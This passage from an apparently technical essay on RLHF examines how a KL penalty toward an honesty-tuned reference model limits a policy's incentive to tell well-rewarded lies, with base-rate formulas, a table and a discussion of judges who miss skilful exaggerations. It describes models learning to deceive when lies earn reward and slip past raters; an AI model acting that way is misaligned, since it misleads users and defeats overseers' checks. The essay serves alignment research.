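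For the KL penalty, the effect of keeping the 4chan text depends on when developers freeze the reference model. The text made the pretrained model more toxic but the treated model less toxic. Keeping it would therefore give developers a worse reference if they used the pretrained model, but could give them a better one if they used the treated model.

### A reference model tuned for honesty

This suggests leaving the text as it is and training the reference model not to lie. A developer could tune a pretrained model on honest answers, including answers to people who would rather hear something else, and use the result as the reference. Cundy and Gleave's finding that a stronger KL penalty toward an honest reference reduced deception supports the idea. The penalty would also help preserve the model's honesty during later training, which can otherwise weaken it.

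Beam's developers did something similar. They trained a separate teacher from their pretrained model on the principles they wanted the final model to follow. They then used on-policy distillation to combine it with a second teacher, which had been trained by large-scale reinforcement learning. In on-policy distillation, a model writes its own replies and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the first teacher as a model for safety and alignment in general, so honesty was at most part of what it was trained for. Distillation also trains the model to imitate the teacher, whereas a KL penalty only limits how far a policy moves from the reference model while it is trained on some other reward.

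An honest reference gives the most protection where the usual one is weak. For a reference model that gives in to half of users' objections, honesty tuning that cut the rate to 5% would raise the divergence of a policy that always gives in from 0.7 nats to 3.0. By the base-rate arithmetic, though, this is still a modest deterrent to a well-rewarded lie. Suppose that developers want a lie to appear in no more than 5% of replies after full optimisation. Its base rate *p* must then satisfy

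$$p \le \frac{1}{1+19\,e^{\Delta r/\beta}}$$

where Δ*r* is the lie's advantage in reward and 19 comes from the odds of 95 to 5. The table gives the highest base rate that would be low enough.

| Lie's advantage in reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 in 418,000 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 0.5 points | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 230 |
| 0.2 points | 1 in 140 | 1 in 53 |

Tuning that reduced the exaggerated claim about the sleep remedy from 5% of replies to 1 in 500 would be enough if the claim had an advantage of 0.2 points, but not if the advantage were a full point. An honest reference is therefore most useful alongside a reward model that is nearly right. The strictest figure in the table would also be very hard to verify, because being 95% confident that a lie occurs less than once in 418,000 replies would require checking about 1.25 million replies to similar prompts and finding no lies.

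That person would also have to recognise the lie, and so would whoever chose the examples for the honesty tuning. Suppose judges catch nine in ten exaggerated claims, and tuning removes all of those but leaves the skilful tenth. If the raters in the later RLHF miss the same claims, the tuning has removed only the lies they would have caught anyway, and a one-point advantage at a β of 0.1 is still enough for the best policy to make the remaining claims almost every time.

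Judges can also mark a true statement as false because it is unwelcome. Suppose their verdicts reduce the share of the reference model's replies that contain such a statement from one half to one in a hundred. For a policy that always makes the statement, the KL divergence from the reference model would then rise from 0.7 to 4.6 nats. Even if the reward model correctly favored the statement, the penalty would pull the policy toward the judges' mistake.

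For these reasons, the people who judge honesty should have different weaknesses from the people who rate replies. They could have sources to consult and more time than the three minutes Wen and colleagues gave their readers, or they could work on questions with known answers. Combining several references, as the pessimistic predictor does, would help for the same reason, but only if their judges had fallen for different lies.
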